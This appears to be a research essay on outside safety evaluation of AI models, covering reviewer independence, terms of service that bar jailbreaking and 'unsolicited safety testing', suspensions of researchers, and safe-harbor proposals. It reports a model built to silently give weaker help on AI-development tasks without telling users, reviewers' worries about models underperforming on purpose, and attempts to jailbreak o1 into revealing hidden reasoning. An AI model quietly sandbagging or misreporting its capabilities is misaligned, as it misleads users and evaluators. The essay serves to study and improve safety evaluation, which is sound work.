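METR publishes more about its working terms than most reviewers do, so its record may not be typical. The broadest study of outside testing is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings about advanced models. They classified 211 of these, or about 19%, as adverse, meaning the finding might reveal a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety policies.

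For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

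Developers may have fixed some of these problems without saying so or without crediting the reviewer, so the 86% probably overstates how often they did nothing. The study also measures what companies did after a report came out, not how candid the reviewer was. We can't tell from the 19% whether reviewers soften their findings either, because nobody knows what share would have been adverse if every reviewer had been frank.

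A developer that can ignore a bad finding with few consequences has little reason to punish the reviewer who published it. The study therefore offers a possible reason for the lack of visible retaliation that is unrelated to developers' tolerance of criticism. But a reviewer who expects the developer to ignore a finding also has less reason to risk access by stating it bluntly.

### Gyges's critique and METR's policy

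Gyges argued in a September 2026 critique that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, that METR's staff know this, and that they can "simply be kicked out" if they cause trouble.

Gyges also pointed to social ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges doubted that METR could meet the independence rules for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

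Personal ties between reviewers and a developer's staff could add to the pressure from the threat of losing access, or influence reviewers even without that threat. A METR employee with no fear of losing access might still hesitate to embarrass a friend at the company. Reviewers and developers' safety staff come from a fairly small field, so it may be hard to find a reviewer with no ties to anyone at the company.

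Gyges's third complaint was about METR's size. METR has about 35 employees, and Gyges thought only a small fraction of them worked directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment partly supports this complaint. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, which is about half a year's work for one person and isn't much for investigating how one of the largest AI companies does its research. A small team can miss a problem even if it has no wish to please the developer, and its report would look the same as a softened one.

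METR has published policies that partly address the risk of softened findings. It calls accuracy and impartiality its highest priority when it assesses companies, and promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. In both November reports, it kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic has also agreed that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

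Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust METR, but it doesn't remove the ties, and no METR policy can stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. METR also hasn't always presented itself as a check on developers. It once explained that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, not METR, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Gyges's objection to that comparison is sound.

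The prediction about METR's behavior has held up less well. Seven weeks after Gyges wrote, METR reported that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold and had given a more favorable account in public than in private. Any fear of losing access did not stop METR's staff from publishing those findings.

### Why the record cannot settle the question

There is no publicly documented case of a developer ending a safety reviewer's pre-release access because of a critical report. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because there have been few critical reports. If each one had a 15% chance of ending the reviewer's access, there would still be a 44% chance of no loss after five reports. That chance would fall below 5% only after 19 reports. METR has published about a dozen assessments of named companies since October 2025, and not all of them were critical.

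The public also sees only the reviews that are published. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review, and other developers may have blocked reports by reviewers who had no right to disclose that they were working on one. The Belfer Center's sample consists of published reports, so it would miss any that were blocked. Published reports also include nothing from blunt researchers whom developers never invited.

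The hardest problem is that nobody has an independent measure of what each report should have concluded, and even a complete set of reports wouldn't provide one. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports tend to criticize the argument or the wording while accepting that the danger was low. A skeptic could see this as a way to sound tough without causing real trouble, but an honest reviewer would write the same thing if the models weren't yet very dangerous and the company had argued its case badly. Months of public use support the second explanation for Opus 4.6, but outsiders can't see enough of the evidence for the November conclusions to choose between the two.

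### How researchers could test for softening

A simple comparison of reports on the same model by reviewers with and without special access could hide softening, because reviewers with access also see more evidence. In the November assessment, as Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had mostly kept its old pace, apart from one jump. The acceleration became much clearer once METR added internal models, which made its conclusion more alarming. A reviewer with access could therefore soften a finding considerably and still sound more worried than outsiders who knew less.

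Researchers could test whether dependence on a developer softens findings by giving the same transcripts from a public model to reviewers who rely on the developer for access and reviewers who don't. Each reviewer would write a one-page summary, and judges would rate how serious it makes the problem sound without knowing who wrote it. If the reviewers who rely on the developer wrote milder summaries, better information couldn't explain the difference.

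Such a study would need many reviewers. Suppose judges use a ten-point scale, reviewers' scores typically vary by about two points, and dependence on the developer lowers scores by one point. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 63 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Far fewer organizations than that have pre-release access. Researchers could recruit individual employees instead, but colleagues tend to think alike, so 63 people from five organizations would provide less evidence than 63 independent reviewers.

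The two groups might also differ in other ways, such as training or friendships. A developer could control for this by choosing some reviewers at random before anyone starts work and guaranteeing them access to its next two models. Those reviewers would have less to lose from a blunt report. If they wrote harsher reports than the others, the likely reason would be that the others feared losing access. This is the most direct test of whether that fear softens findings, but a developer would have to agree to run it.

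A test with planted flaws would supply the missing benchmark. A neutral body, such as a government institute, could train a model to misbehave in a known way and give it to reviewers who had agreed in advance that some models might contain such flaws. Researchers could then compare the logs with the reviewers' reports to distinguish those who failed to find the problem from those who found it but didn't report it. Suppose 16 of 20 reviewers trigger the flaw but only 10 of them mention it in their summaries. Researchers could check whether the six who left it out were the ones hoping for another invitation.

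As an easier first step, reviewers could deposit a sealed copy of each report with a trusted outside body before the developer sees it. That body would later compare the copy with the published text and describe any changes without revealing secrets. In the May review, the reviewer could have deposited the March 25 list of disagreements and the April 14 draft. The comparison would show how much a report changes after the developer reads it, but not what the reviewer had already decided to leave out.

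Developers and reviewers could also keep a shared register of every request for access, its outcome and any renewal. If blunt reports ended access 15% of the time and mild ones 2% of the time, researchers would need nearly 70 renewal decisions after each kind of report to detect the difference reliably. At the current pace that would take many years, although pooling records from several developers would help. One early entry would be OpenAI's decision whether to invite Apollo Research back after Apollo's public complaint in December 2026.

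## Terms of service that restrict safety research

Unlike Apollo or METR, most independent researchers accept the same terms as any other customer, and those terms, read literally, forbid many ordinary safety studies. Developers often don't enforce the terms against researchers. But a researcher who has broken a rule can lose their account for it later, perhaps after publishing something the developer dislikes.

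Several documents govern each account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, apply to all its products, while its *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to all users, but API customers must also follow the company's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and individual subscribers must follow its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Whether a test is allowed can therefore depend on which account is used to run it.

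### What the terms forbid

| Restriction | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Bars circumventing safeguards, and "unsolicited safety testing" | Bars jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) without prior authorization |
| Reverse engineering | Bars attempts to discover the underlying components or extract hidden reasoning | Bars reverse engineering or duplicating the services |
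| Automated collection | Bars automatic extraction of outputs from consumer products | Bars scripts and bots on consumer accounts, but allows them with an API key |
| Competing models | Bars using outputs to help train substitutes for its models | Bars using outputs to train any AI model without prior authorization |
| Publishing results | No ban in these terms | No express ban, but consumer terms bar uses that could harm its reputation |

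A researcher might translate harmful requests into less widely spoken languages to test whether a model refuses them as reliably as it does in English. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders have found real weaknesses this way. But the test involves trying to get past the model's safeguards, and both companies forbid that.

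OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" applies even to tests that don't try to get around safeguards. Read literally, it would bar a psychologist from asking ChatGPT 200 questions in the voice of a depressed user and counting how often it suggests getting help. OpenAI may mean something narrower, because in the same policies it lets customers use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking, within its limits on training other models. But it doesn't explain how evaluating a model's safety differs from safety testing.

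Both companies make exceptions for people who get permission. OpenAI may exempt partners case by case, for an approved use and under set conditions. Anthropic can authorize jailbreaking, and it runs programs that let cybersecurity and life sciences researchers apply for adjusted safeguards. Its policy also exempts security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, but this mainly helps people using Claude to test other software rather than people who want to test Claude.

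Bans on reverse engineering can apply to a researcher who only wants to know why a chatbot refused to answer a question. The refusal might come from the model, a separate filter or the app, and Longpre and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to tell which. A researcher who varied the question systematically to find out would be trying to discover an underlying component of the service. Neither company's clause has an exception for research. The only exception in their consumer terms is where the law forbids such a restriction.

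The rules on automated collection make it hard to study rare failures in the products most people use. The researcher in the earlier example, who needed about 500 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing one, would have to type all 500 by hand on a consumer account. Both companies allow scripts to use the API, but the app may add its own instructions, filters and memory of past chats, so a result from the API may not apply to the app.

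OpenAI tightened its rules on competing models in November. Customers can't use its models to create, label, score or filter training data for models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's. A university group would break this rule if it used an OpenAI model to grade the answers of a safer, freely available chatbot it was training to replace ChatGPT. Anthropic's usage policy covers the training of any AI model, so a student also couldn't use Claude's answers to train a small program that recognizes bad medical advice. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid only the training of competing models, but they require customers to follow the usage policy.

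OpenAI's *Business terms* contain a partial exception that lets customers use outputs to build a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, if they don't distribute it. The student could build the program under these terms but couldn't give it to other researchers to check.

The new rule also covers evaluation outputs that someone later supplies for training. A researcher who publishes thousands of transcripts so that others can check a finding isn't supplying them for training, but anyone could train on them, so a cautious researcher may publish fewer. Readers would then find it harder to tell whether the researcher had softened the wording of the finding.

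Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms expressly forbid customers to publish test results, and both give customers ownership of the outputs. OpenAI users must also follow a separate publication policy, whose 2022 version welcomed research on weaknesses in the company's models. However, Anthropic forbids consumers to use its services in any way that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms." An accurate study showing that Claude gives poor advice to people with eating disorders could fit that description. OpenAI's terms are nearly as broad, since they let the company close an account if its use could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI."

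Google, Meta and xAI have used similar clauses. Google's December 2024 policy barred users from getting around its safety filters but allowed exceptions for scientific or educational reasons. In January 2025, xAI exempted members of an official red team and others it had approved. Each company decided who qualified for its exception. Meta gave researchers more freedom by releasing its Llama models for download, which let them test a copy on their own computers without an account that Meta could suspend. The Llama 2 license barred them from using the model's outputs to improve other language models, but Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024.

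### Earlier bans on publishing test results

Database companies went further than AI developers have by explicitly banning the publication of test results. In 1983, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, reportedly tried to get DeWitt fired. Oracle then added a license term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Other database companies copied it, and these terms became known as DeWitt clauses.

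Researchers kept testing commercial databases but often left out the products' names. In a 2009 comparison of systems for analyzing large amounts of data, DeWitt and six colleagues called one commercial product "DBMS-X". Readers could learn how fast it was, but customers couldn't tell which product to avoid. Omitting the name softened the finding, even if the researchers' figures were accurate.

Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, similarly told customers that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. After the magazine *Network World* published an unfavorable review of the company's firewall in 1999, Network Associates used this rule to demand a retraction. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued, and in January 2003 a state court ruled against the company.

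The court objected to Network Associates presenting the ban as part of "rules and regulations", which could make customers think that the law, rather than the company, forbade them to publish. The ruling therefore didn't establish that every ban on publishing reviews is unlawful. It does show that such a ban can discourage people even if a court would refuse to enforce it, since most customers never go to court to find out.

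AI developers have less need for a DeWitt clause than database companies did. A company that sold database software on a disk couldn't easily stop a customer from running more tests, so it tried to control what the customer published. An AI developer can suspend the customer's account or change how the model answers.

### What has changed since 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of leading developers prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Several companies promised some protection to people looking for conventional security holes, such as a way into someone else's account, but these promises generally didn't cover attempts to make a model produce hate speech or dangerous instructions. Meta and Anthropic also kept "sole discretion"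 to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and the review found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. In response to an early draft of the review, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though its scope remained somewhat unclear.

The review also describes how the terms affected researchers' choices. Researchers had an incentive to study less important risks, for example by testing milder attacks or using only text when images might cause more offense. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, and many waited to see what happened to others before starting similar work. Of the ways safety research can be softened, these are the hardest for outsiders to detect.

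This evidence comes from informal discussions among the reviewers and their colleagues, who were campaigning for better protection and may have remembered the worst cases most clearly. But they spoke only with people who had chosen to do safety research, so they would have missed anyone the terms had deterred from doing it.

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, by some of the same researchers, again found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Companies still did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security.

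By late 2026, researchers had more ways to ask for permission or challenge a decision. Anthropic had programs for cybersecurity and biology, and its consumer terms mentioned appeals against suspension, which the 2024 review had not found. OpenAI expressly allowed evaluation and benchmarking, but it also banned unsolicited safety testing by name and had broadened its rules on training data. People with ordinary accounts still had no general right to look for dangerous behavior without asking first.

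### Limits built into Claude Fable 5

A developer can also restrict research through the model itself. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on June 9, 2026. The original system card, a 319-page account of the model and its safety tests, disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with some work on building advanced language models, without telling users when it did so.

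The limits covered requests related to "frontier LLM development". Anthropic's examples were systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of specialized chips. Fable kept answering these requests, but less effectively. When it detected a request about cybersecurity or biology, it openly passed the request to an older model. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the original method as changing Claude's capabilities while it was running.

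Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up AI development overall, and especially helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. But it reasoned that the companies it most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break the terms, so a technical limit would work better than a written rule.

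The limits applied to the publicly available version of the model. Anthropic gives some invited evaluators helpful-only versions, which may also have avoided these limits, but an academic with an API account did not have that option.

Critics reacted within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in such an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same kind of research while sabotaging everyone else's. Another critic argued in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* that the line between developing advanced models and doing AI research, including much safety research, was extremely blurry.

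Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the original text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those organizations sent an average number of requests and accounted for all the affected traffic, the limits would have weakened at least 30% of their requests. They were probably heavier users than average, which would make the share smaller. Still, the average across all customers is of little help in estimating the effect on a group that measures how well Claude does AI research.

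Within a day of the release, Anthropic reversed its decision to keep the limits secret. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, while warning that visible limits might block more harmless requests at first. The Claude app now tells users when it has passed their request to an Opus model. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason. Anthropic now gives these refusals a separate label, "frontier_llm", so testers can count them.

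Anthropic kept the restriction itself and still lists a narrow set of development tasks that Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, will not perform.

### How a hidden limit distorts a measurement

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of AI research tasks, but a hidden limit cuts its success rate to 20% on half of them. A tester who doesn't know about the limit will measure an overall success rate of 40%.

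The tester would get the same score from a model that could solve only 40% of the tasks and had no limit, or from one that could solve 80% but faced the limit on two-thirds of the tasks. Running the tasks 10,000 times wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of 40%. The tester could then report in good faith that the model was much less capable than it was. This has the same effect on readers as a softened finding, even though the tester isn't afraid of losing access.

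A hidden limit can also look like deception by the model. If a model performed well on most subjects but unexpectedly poorly on AI research, a tester might suspect it of underperforming on purpose. A tester who didn't know about the limit couldn't tell whether the model or its developer was responsible, and investigating might break the ban on reverse engineering.

If the limit is visible, the tester can at least report how often it applied. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard stopped it and Opus 4.8 finished the task. With those handoffs included, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, the unrestricted version of the model, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone.

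These figures imply that Fable should have scored about 86.9% if the safeguards had interrupted a typical selection of tasks and Opus had done as well on them as it usually does. Fable's actual score of 84.3% may be lower because the interrupted tasks were harder than average, or because switching models partway through hurt performance. The difference is also small enough that chance could explain some of it. Outsiders could not have considered any of these explanations if Anthropic had published only the 84.3%.

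Even a visible limit leaves a gap in the evidence. If Fable refuses to design AI chips, a tester can't find out how well it could design them, and dropping the refused tasks removes the ones that matter most to someone studying whether AI can speed up its own development. Because the limit is visible, the tester can at least report the gap.

Disclosure may also matter for tests that no hidden limit affected, because once a developer has secretly weakened a model's answers on one subject, a tester has reason to wonder whether a low score on any other subject has the same cause. Anthropic disclosed the limit on page 13 of its system card, which is how critics learned of it, but a researcher who hadn't read that page would have had no warning.

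### Whether narrower wording would protect developers

Developers have good reasons for some of these terms. A researcher testing whether a model will help with a weapon may type the same words as a criminal who wants that help. If the terms allowed anyone to jailbreak a model for research, the criminal could claim to be a researcher. Developers also want to stop rivals from copying a model by training on its answers. OpenAI argues that such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards.

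The risk of misuse justifies some control over tests that could produce dangerous instructions, but not a ban on testing how a chatbot responds to a depressed user or whether it flatters people who are wrong. OpenAI could delete the words "unsolicited safety testing" and still forbid people from circumventing its safeguards. It would lose little protection, and researchers could do many harmless studies without breaking the rules.

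Jailbreaking is harder to deal with. A developer could allow it on condition that researchers stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, report it privately and don't publish dangerous details. But the developer wouldn't know whether someone had kept to these conditions until after the model had answered. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, it is reasonable for the developer to check who researchers are before they start. Anthropic's verification programs suggest this is practical, at least in a few fields.

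A ban on copying can be narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's rule depends on whether someone intends to build a substitute for its models, which would leave the student free to train a classifier that spots bad medical advice. Developers could also let researchers share such classifiers, since a program that only labels text can't replace a chatbot. Limiting the number of requests would also help prevent copying, because copying a model's abilities usually takes far more answers than a safety study does. A rival could get around the limit by spreading its requests over many accounts, but Anthropic already has a separate rule against that.

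Anthropic's clause on reputational harm does not prevent copying, and the company has other rules against misuse. Waiving the clause for people who publish accurate research would therefore not expose the company to either risk.

Better wording would do least to address the concern behind Fable's limits. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert proposed giving access without these safeguards to academics and nonprofit researchers whose identities Anthropic had verified. This would keep out competitors who lied about who they were. But Anthropic was also worried about the overall pace of AI progress, and an honest academic who publishes a better way to train models speeds up everyone. An exception only for people who measure a model's abilities, rather than use it to build new models, would carry less of this risk.

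Exceptions that depend on a developer's permission put ordinary researchers in much the same position as invited ones, because the developer can approve people it expects to be lenient and reject the others. Published criteria would make this harder to do unnoticed. Even so, a researcher who meets every condition could still lose an API account with Anthropic, because its commercial terms let it end any customer's agreement with 30 days' notice, without claiming that the customer broke a rule.

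## Account suspensions and technical safe harbors

Developers have too many users for their staff to monitor each one, so software usually initiates suspensions. It often can't distinguish a red teamer's activity from a criminal's. Most of the suspensions that users have described in detail look like mistakes of this kind, though a few look more like penalties for what a researcher found.

### From automatic flag to appeal

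Anthropic uses detection models to flag content that may be harmful, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*. The mildest result is a single blocked request, and Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule.

If Anthropic suspects that someone has broken its usage policy, it may warn them or slow, limit, suspend or close their account, without having to establish that a violation took place. For API customers, Anthropic links warnings to the amount of violating behavior across the whole account. If ten people in a university lab share an account and one student sends 2,000 prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards, the other nine could lose access too.

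OpenAI similarly warns users about certain violations and may deactivate an account if they don't fix the problem in time, which implies that other violations may bring no warning. The company said in its account of GPT-4, quoted by Longpre and colleagues, that it used both automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules.

Both companies let suspended users appeal, but the company that closed the account also decides the appeal. Neither gives a deadline for an answer on its help page, and Anthropic warned on its page of longer waits than usual. In the meantime, Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through another account and other customers from giving them access. A colleague who let a suspended researcher finish a study on their lab's account would be breaking the rules too.

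According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. There was roughly one appeal for every 29 bans, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. A year earlier, there were 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals, and only about 3% of appeals succeeded (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes or that it had become better at correcting them.

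These figures don't show how researchers were affected, because Anthropic doesn't count them separately. Many of the bans also have nothing to do with dangerous requests. For example, Anthropic bans people for opening accounts in places it doesn't serve. Only the 2026 page lists the rules on supported regions among its grounds for a ban, so some of the increase may come from a broader count.

### Why filters catch so many red teamers

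A filter can work well for almost everyone and still be very hard on researchers. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, including 1,000 held by abusers and 100 held by red teamers.

| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged | Share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusers | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 46% |
| Red teamers | 100 | 60% | 60 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 998,900 | 0.1% | 999 | 51% |

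This filter flags about 60% of red teamers, which is 600 times the rate for ordinary users. The developer might still be quite pleased with it, because it catches nine out of ten abusers and flags only one in a thousand ordinary users. Among the flagged accounts that staff checked, only about one in 33 would belong to a red teamer.

The developer also has little reason to start with red teamers if it wants to reduce its mistakes. Flagging half as many red teamers would spare 30 accounts, compared with about 500 if it flagged half as many ordinary users.

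Appeals help researchers only if the staff who decide them can recognize research. Suppose staff restore 90% of the ordinary users who were flagged but only half of the flagged red teamers, because the red teamers' records contain real attempts to defeat the safeguards. Thirty red teamers, or 30% of the group, would stay suspended, compared with about 100 ordinary users, or one in 10,000.

The real rates are unknown and must vary a great deal by subject. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot flatters people will be flagged far less often than one who tests whether it will help with a cyberattack, which gives researchers another reason to choose the milder subject.

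### Disputes over "cyber abuse" flags

In 2026, several people complained on OpenAI's user forum that the company had wrongly accused them of "Cyber Abuse". The most detailed complaint from a researcher is *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, by a PhD candidate who studies the security of language models. The candidate's prompts were for academic work that included reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When OpenAI deactivated the account, the candidate lost access to the API, prepaid credits and more than two years of conversations.

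According to the candidate, a human specialist at OpenAI reviewed the research within hours and wrote, "We have determined that we incorrectly issued a warning on your account." But the account stayed locked. The candidate thought an automated "final decision" had already gone through and nobody had reversed it. A support worker replied publicly, promised to investigate and moved the conversation to a private ticket.

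Other users had no such admission to show. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026), a developer wrote that OpenAI had deactivated an account on June 21 after the developer's team used Codex to look for weaknesses in its own app. OpenAI rejected the appeal. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter blamed a deactivation on résumés pasted into ChatGPT to screen candidates for offensive-security jobs. OpenAI replied that it would "no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case." The recruiter had seen other users quote the same sentence and doubted that a person had read the appeal.

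In *Account Deactivated*, someone apparently from OpenAI's support staff confirmed to rvarella that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and that the company had fixed it. They invited people who were still locked out to open a support ticket.

These are one-sided accounts, and the developer and the recruiter weren't reviewing the safety of OpenAI's models. But all three users blamed faulty automation rather than a reaction to something they had published. If the PhD candidate's account is accurate, even a researcher OpenAI had cleared could stay locked out, so a better filter would solve only part of the problem.

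### Warnings over o1's hidden reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Users saw a summary of the reasoning but not the original text. Within days, OpenAI emailed some people who had tried to get the model to reveal that text, telling them to stop or risk losing access to the model. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla programs that reward people for finding flaws in AI systems. Figueroa said publicly that the email came after a series of jailbreak attempts.

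When OpenAI released the model, it said it was hiding the reasoning because of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble. The warnings came so soon after the release that few people could have finished a serious study, so OpenAI was probably enforcing a rule rather than punishing researchers for their findings.

Under the rule, independent researchers still risked losing their accounts if they tried to read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. Apollo Research later looked for such signs with OpenAI's permission.

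### Southen and Midjourney

Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had done so most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Outsiders therefore can't judge which suspensions were mistakes, and the companies can't respond to specific complaints.

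Reid Southen, an artist who worked with the AI critic Gary Marcus, found that the image generator Midjourney produced images very close to copyrighted ones, which the two called a "visual plagiarism problem". According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so replacing his accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made the accounts harder to replace.

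Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is partly Southen's own version of events. The best indication of Midjourney's position is its terms of service, which Longpre and colleagues say the company updated to threaten suspension or legal action over this kind of research. In the December 2023 version, Midjourney told users who knowingly infringed copyright, and cost the company money by doing so, that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

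The wording of that clause covers infringement and doesn't mention research. But the obvious way to test whether an image generator copies films is to request images that might turn out to be copies, so Midjourney could treat the test itself as a violation. The repeated suspensions and the change of terms make retaliation plausible, but the published evidence doesn't rule out that Midjourney was enforcing its rules against someone who kept returning after a ban.

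### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Social media companies had similar disputes with researchers before AI developers did. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who ran the Ad Observatory at New York University, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them, and the team used the records to study who paid for the ads and whom they reached.

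Facebook cited privacy as its reason, arguing that the team was collecting data without permission, including data about people who had never installed the extension. It also pointed to its privacy commitments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that the extension collected information about ads and advertisers, not the volunteers' friends. Edelson accused Facebook of silencing the team because its work often drew attention to problems on the platform. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that its agreement with the agency didn't bar exceptions for good-faith research.

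Facebook had objected to the extension since the previous autumn, so it hadn't invented the complaint in response to one embarrassing finding. But the FTC's letter undermined one of Facebook's main justifications. According to Edelson, the suspension also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project, many of whom weren't involved in the dispute.

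### Telling a mistake from retaliation

A developer may suspend researchers by mistake for running a test, or in retaliation for what they report. If a filter suspends red teamers whatever they conclude, a mild report won't protect their accounts, so their best protection is to run tamer tests. If a developer suspends people for embarrassing it, researchers also have a reason to soften their reports.

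A suspension soon after a critical report is weak evidence of retaliation. Suppose each of the 100 red teamers in the earlier example publishes one critical finding in a year, and the filter flags 60 of them at random times that year. By chance alone, it would flag about five of them in the month after they published, and all five would have good reason to suspect the developer.

Comparing the critics with people who ran similar tests but published nothing would be more informative. If the developer suspended the critics much more often, the filter alone would be an unlikely explanation. The developer's response to an appeal is also some evidence, since a company that made an honest mistake should be willing to restore the account once the researcher explains the work. It isn't conclusive, though, because OpenAI reportedly admitted its error in the PhD candidate's case and still left the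 account locked.

Because the terms forbid so many ordinary tests, an honest explanation of a suspension would also have to include why the developer took no action against others who ran similar tests.

### How a technical safe harbor would work

In a technical safe harbor, a developer commits not to suspend or restrict good-faith researchers' accounts because of their testing. Protection from lawsuits is a separate promise. Longpre and colleagues offer the fullest proposal, asking developers to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize these researchers, to restore access for anyone they penalize by mistake, and not to limit research because it might be against the company's interests.

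In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across other people's private information, they would have to stop testing and delete the data.

The proposal would move much of the vetting from developers to universities, government bodies and nonprofits. Each organization would get its own API keys, choose which researchers could use them and be responsible for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American program through which developers already provide computing credits. They also point out that Meta has let researchers study its users' data through the University of Michigan.

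Researchers would register each project in advance, giving their names, institutions and API keys, the sensitive topics they planned to test, and a timetable. If the developer's filter later flagged an account, staff would look it up in the register. They could suspend an unregistered account as usual. For a registered one, they would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the flagged requests matched the planned topics and dates, and whether the researcher had broken the rules on reporting flaws.

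Suppose a university team registers a three-month study of whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice about dieting. In the second month, a filter flags the account for requests about extreme fasting. The requests match the registered study, so the developer leaves the account open. The registration wouldn't cover requests for malicious software from the same account.

The developer could still suspend a researcher who passed all these checks if it had other concerns, but it would have to give its reasons to the researcher's institution or supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to someone independent of the developer, under published criteria and within a set time, such as 30 days. This is the largest difference from the appeals OpenAI and Anthropic offer now.

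Thirty days is still a long time in this field. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a researcher who won an appeal after a month could have lost much of the time when the findings mattered most. A developer could reduce this harm by restricting the account during the appeal instead of closing it.

The proposal would also have done little for Southen. He was an artist working alone, outside any recognized research institution, so Midjourney could have refused him protection at the first check. A nonprofit could sponsor people like him, but it would be responsible for their conduct, and a cautious one might turn away the riskiest projects. Longpre and colleagues warn that a developer might accept only a few partner organizations or leave out the more critical ones, so they would give the American program a role in choosing the partners.

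A developer can give researchers some protection without any of these arrangements. In 2024, Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed deliberate stress testing and adversarial attacks on its API as long as testers reported any harmful output immediately and used it only to document the problem. Testers didn't need an institutional affiliation. But the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary of the safe harbor proposal, noted that Cohere made no explicit legal promise.

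### Abusers who pose as researchers

Here too, criminals might claim to be researchers, which is a strong objection to a safe harbor that accepts anyone's word. If 200 of the 1,000 abusers in the earlier example claimed protection, along with all 100 red teamers, two-thirds of the protected accounts would belong to abusers.

Suppose that universities and nonprofits check every applicant, turning away 99% of the impostors and, by mistake, 10% of the red teamers. Two abusers and 90 red teamers would get protection. The filter would have flagged 54 of those red teamers, who could now keep working. It would probably have caught both abusers too, but it already misses 100 others, so about 102 abusers would escape instead of 100.

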